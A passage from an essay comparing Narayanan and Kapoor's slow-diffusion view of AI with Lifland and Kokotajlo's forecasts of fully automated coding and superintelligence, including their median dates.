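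The reply is much stronger for research than for the rest of the economy. A model can prove a theorem without anyone's permission, and a proof-checking program can confirm the result, but a hospital has to deal with patients, regulators and its own staff before it can change how it works. Such delays should carry over from the older cases as long as people make the decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker if it assumes that people will also do all the work of reorganizing, because a capable enough AI could do much of it. That assumption would be the same kind of static baseline that misled Jevons about fuel.

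Forecasters who expect a sudden takeoff also have trouble dating it. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that if AI progress continued at the slower pace they had measured, and growth in computing power and staff slowed as they expected, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence would come between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Their median forecasts are later. Kokotajlo's is for full coding automation in 2029 and superintelligence about a year later, while Lifland's is for full coding automation in the early 2030s and superintelligence about two years after that. If no takeoff has happened by the mid-2030s, that will count against both forecasts, but it won't yet prove Narayanan and Kapoor right, because their timescale is decades.
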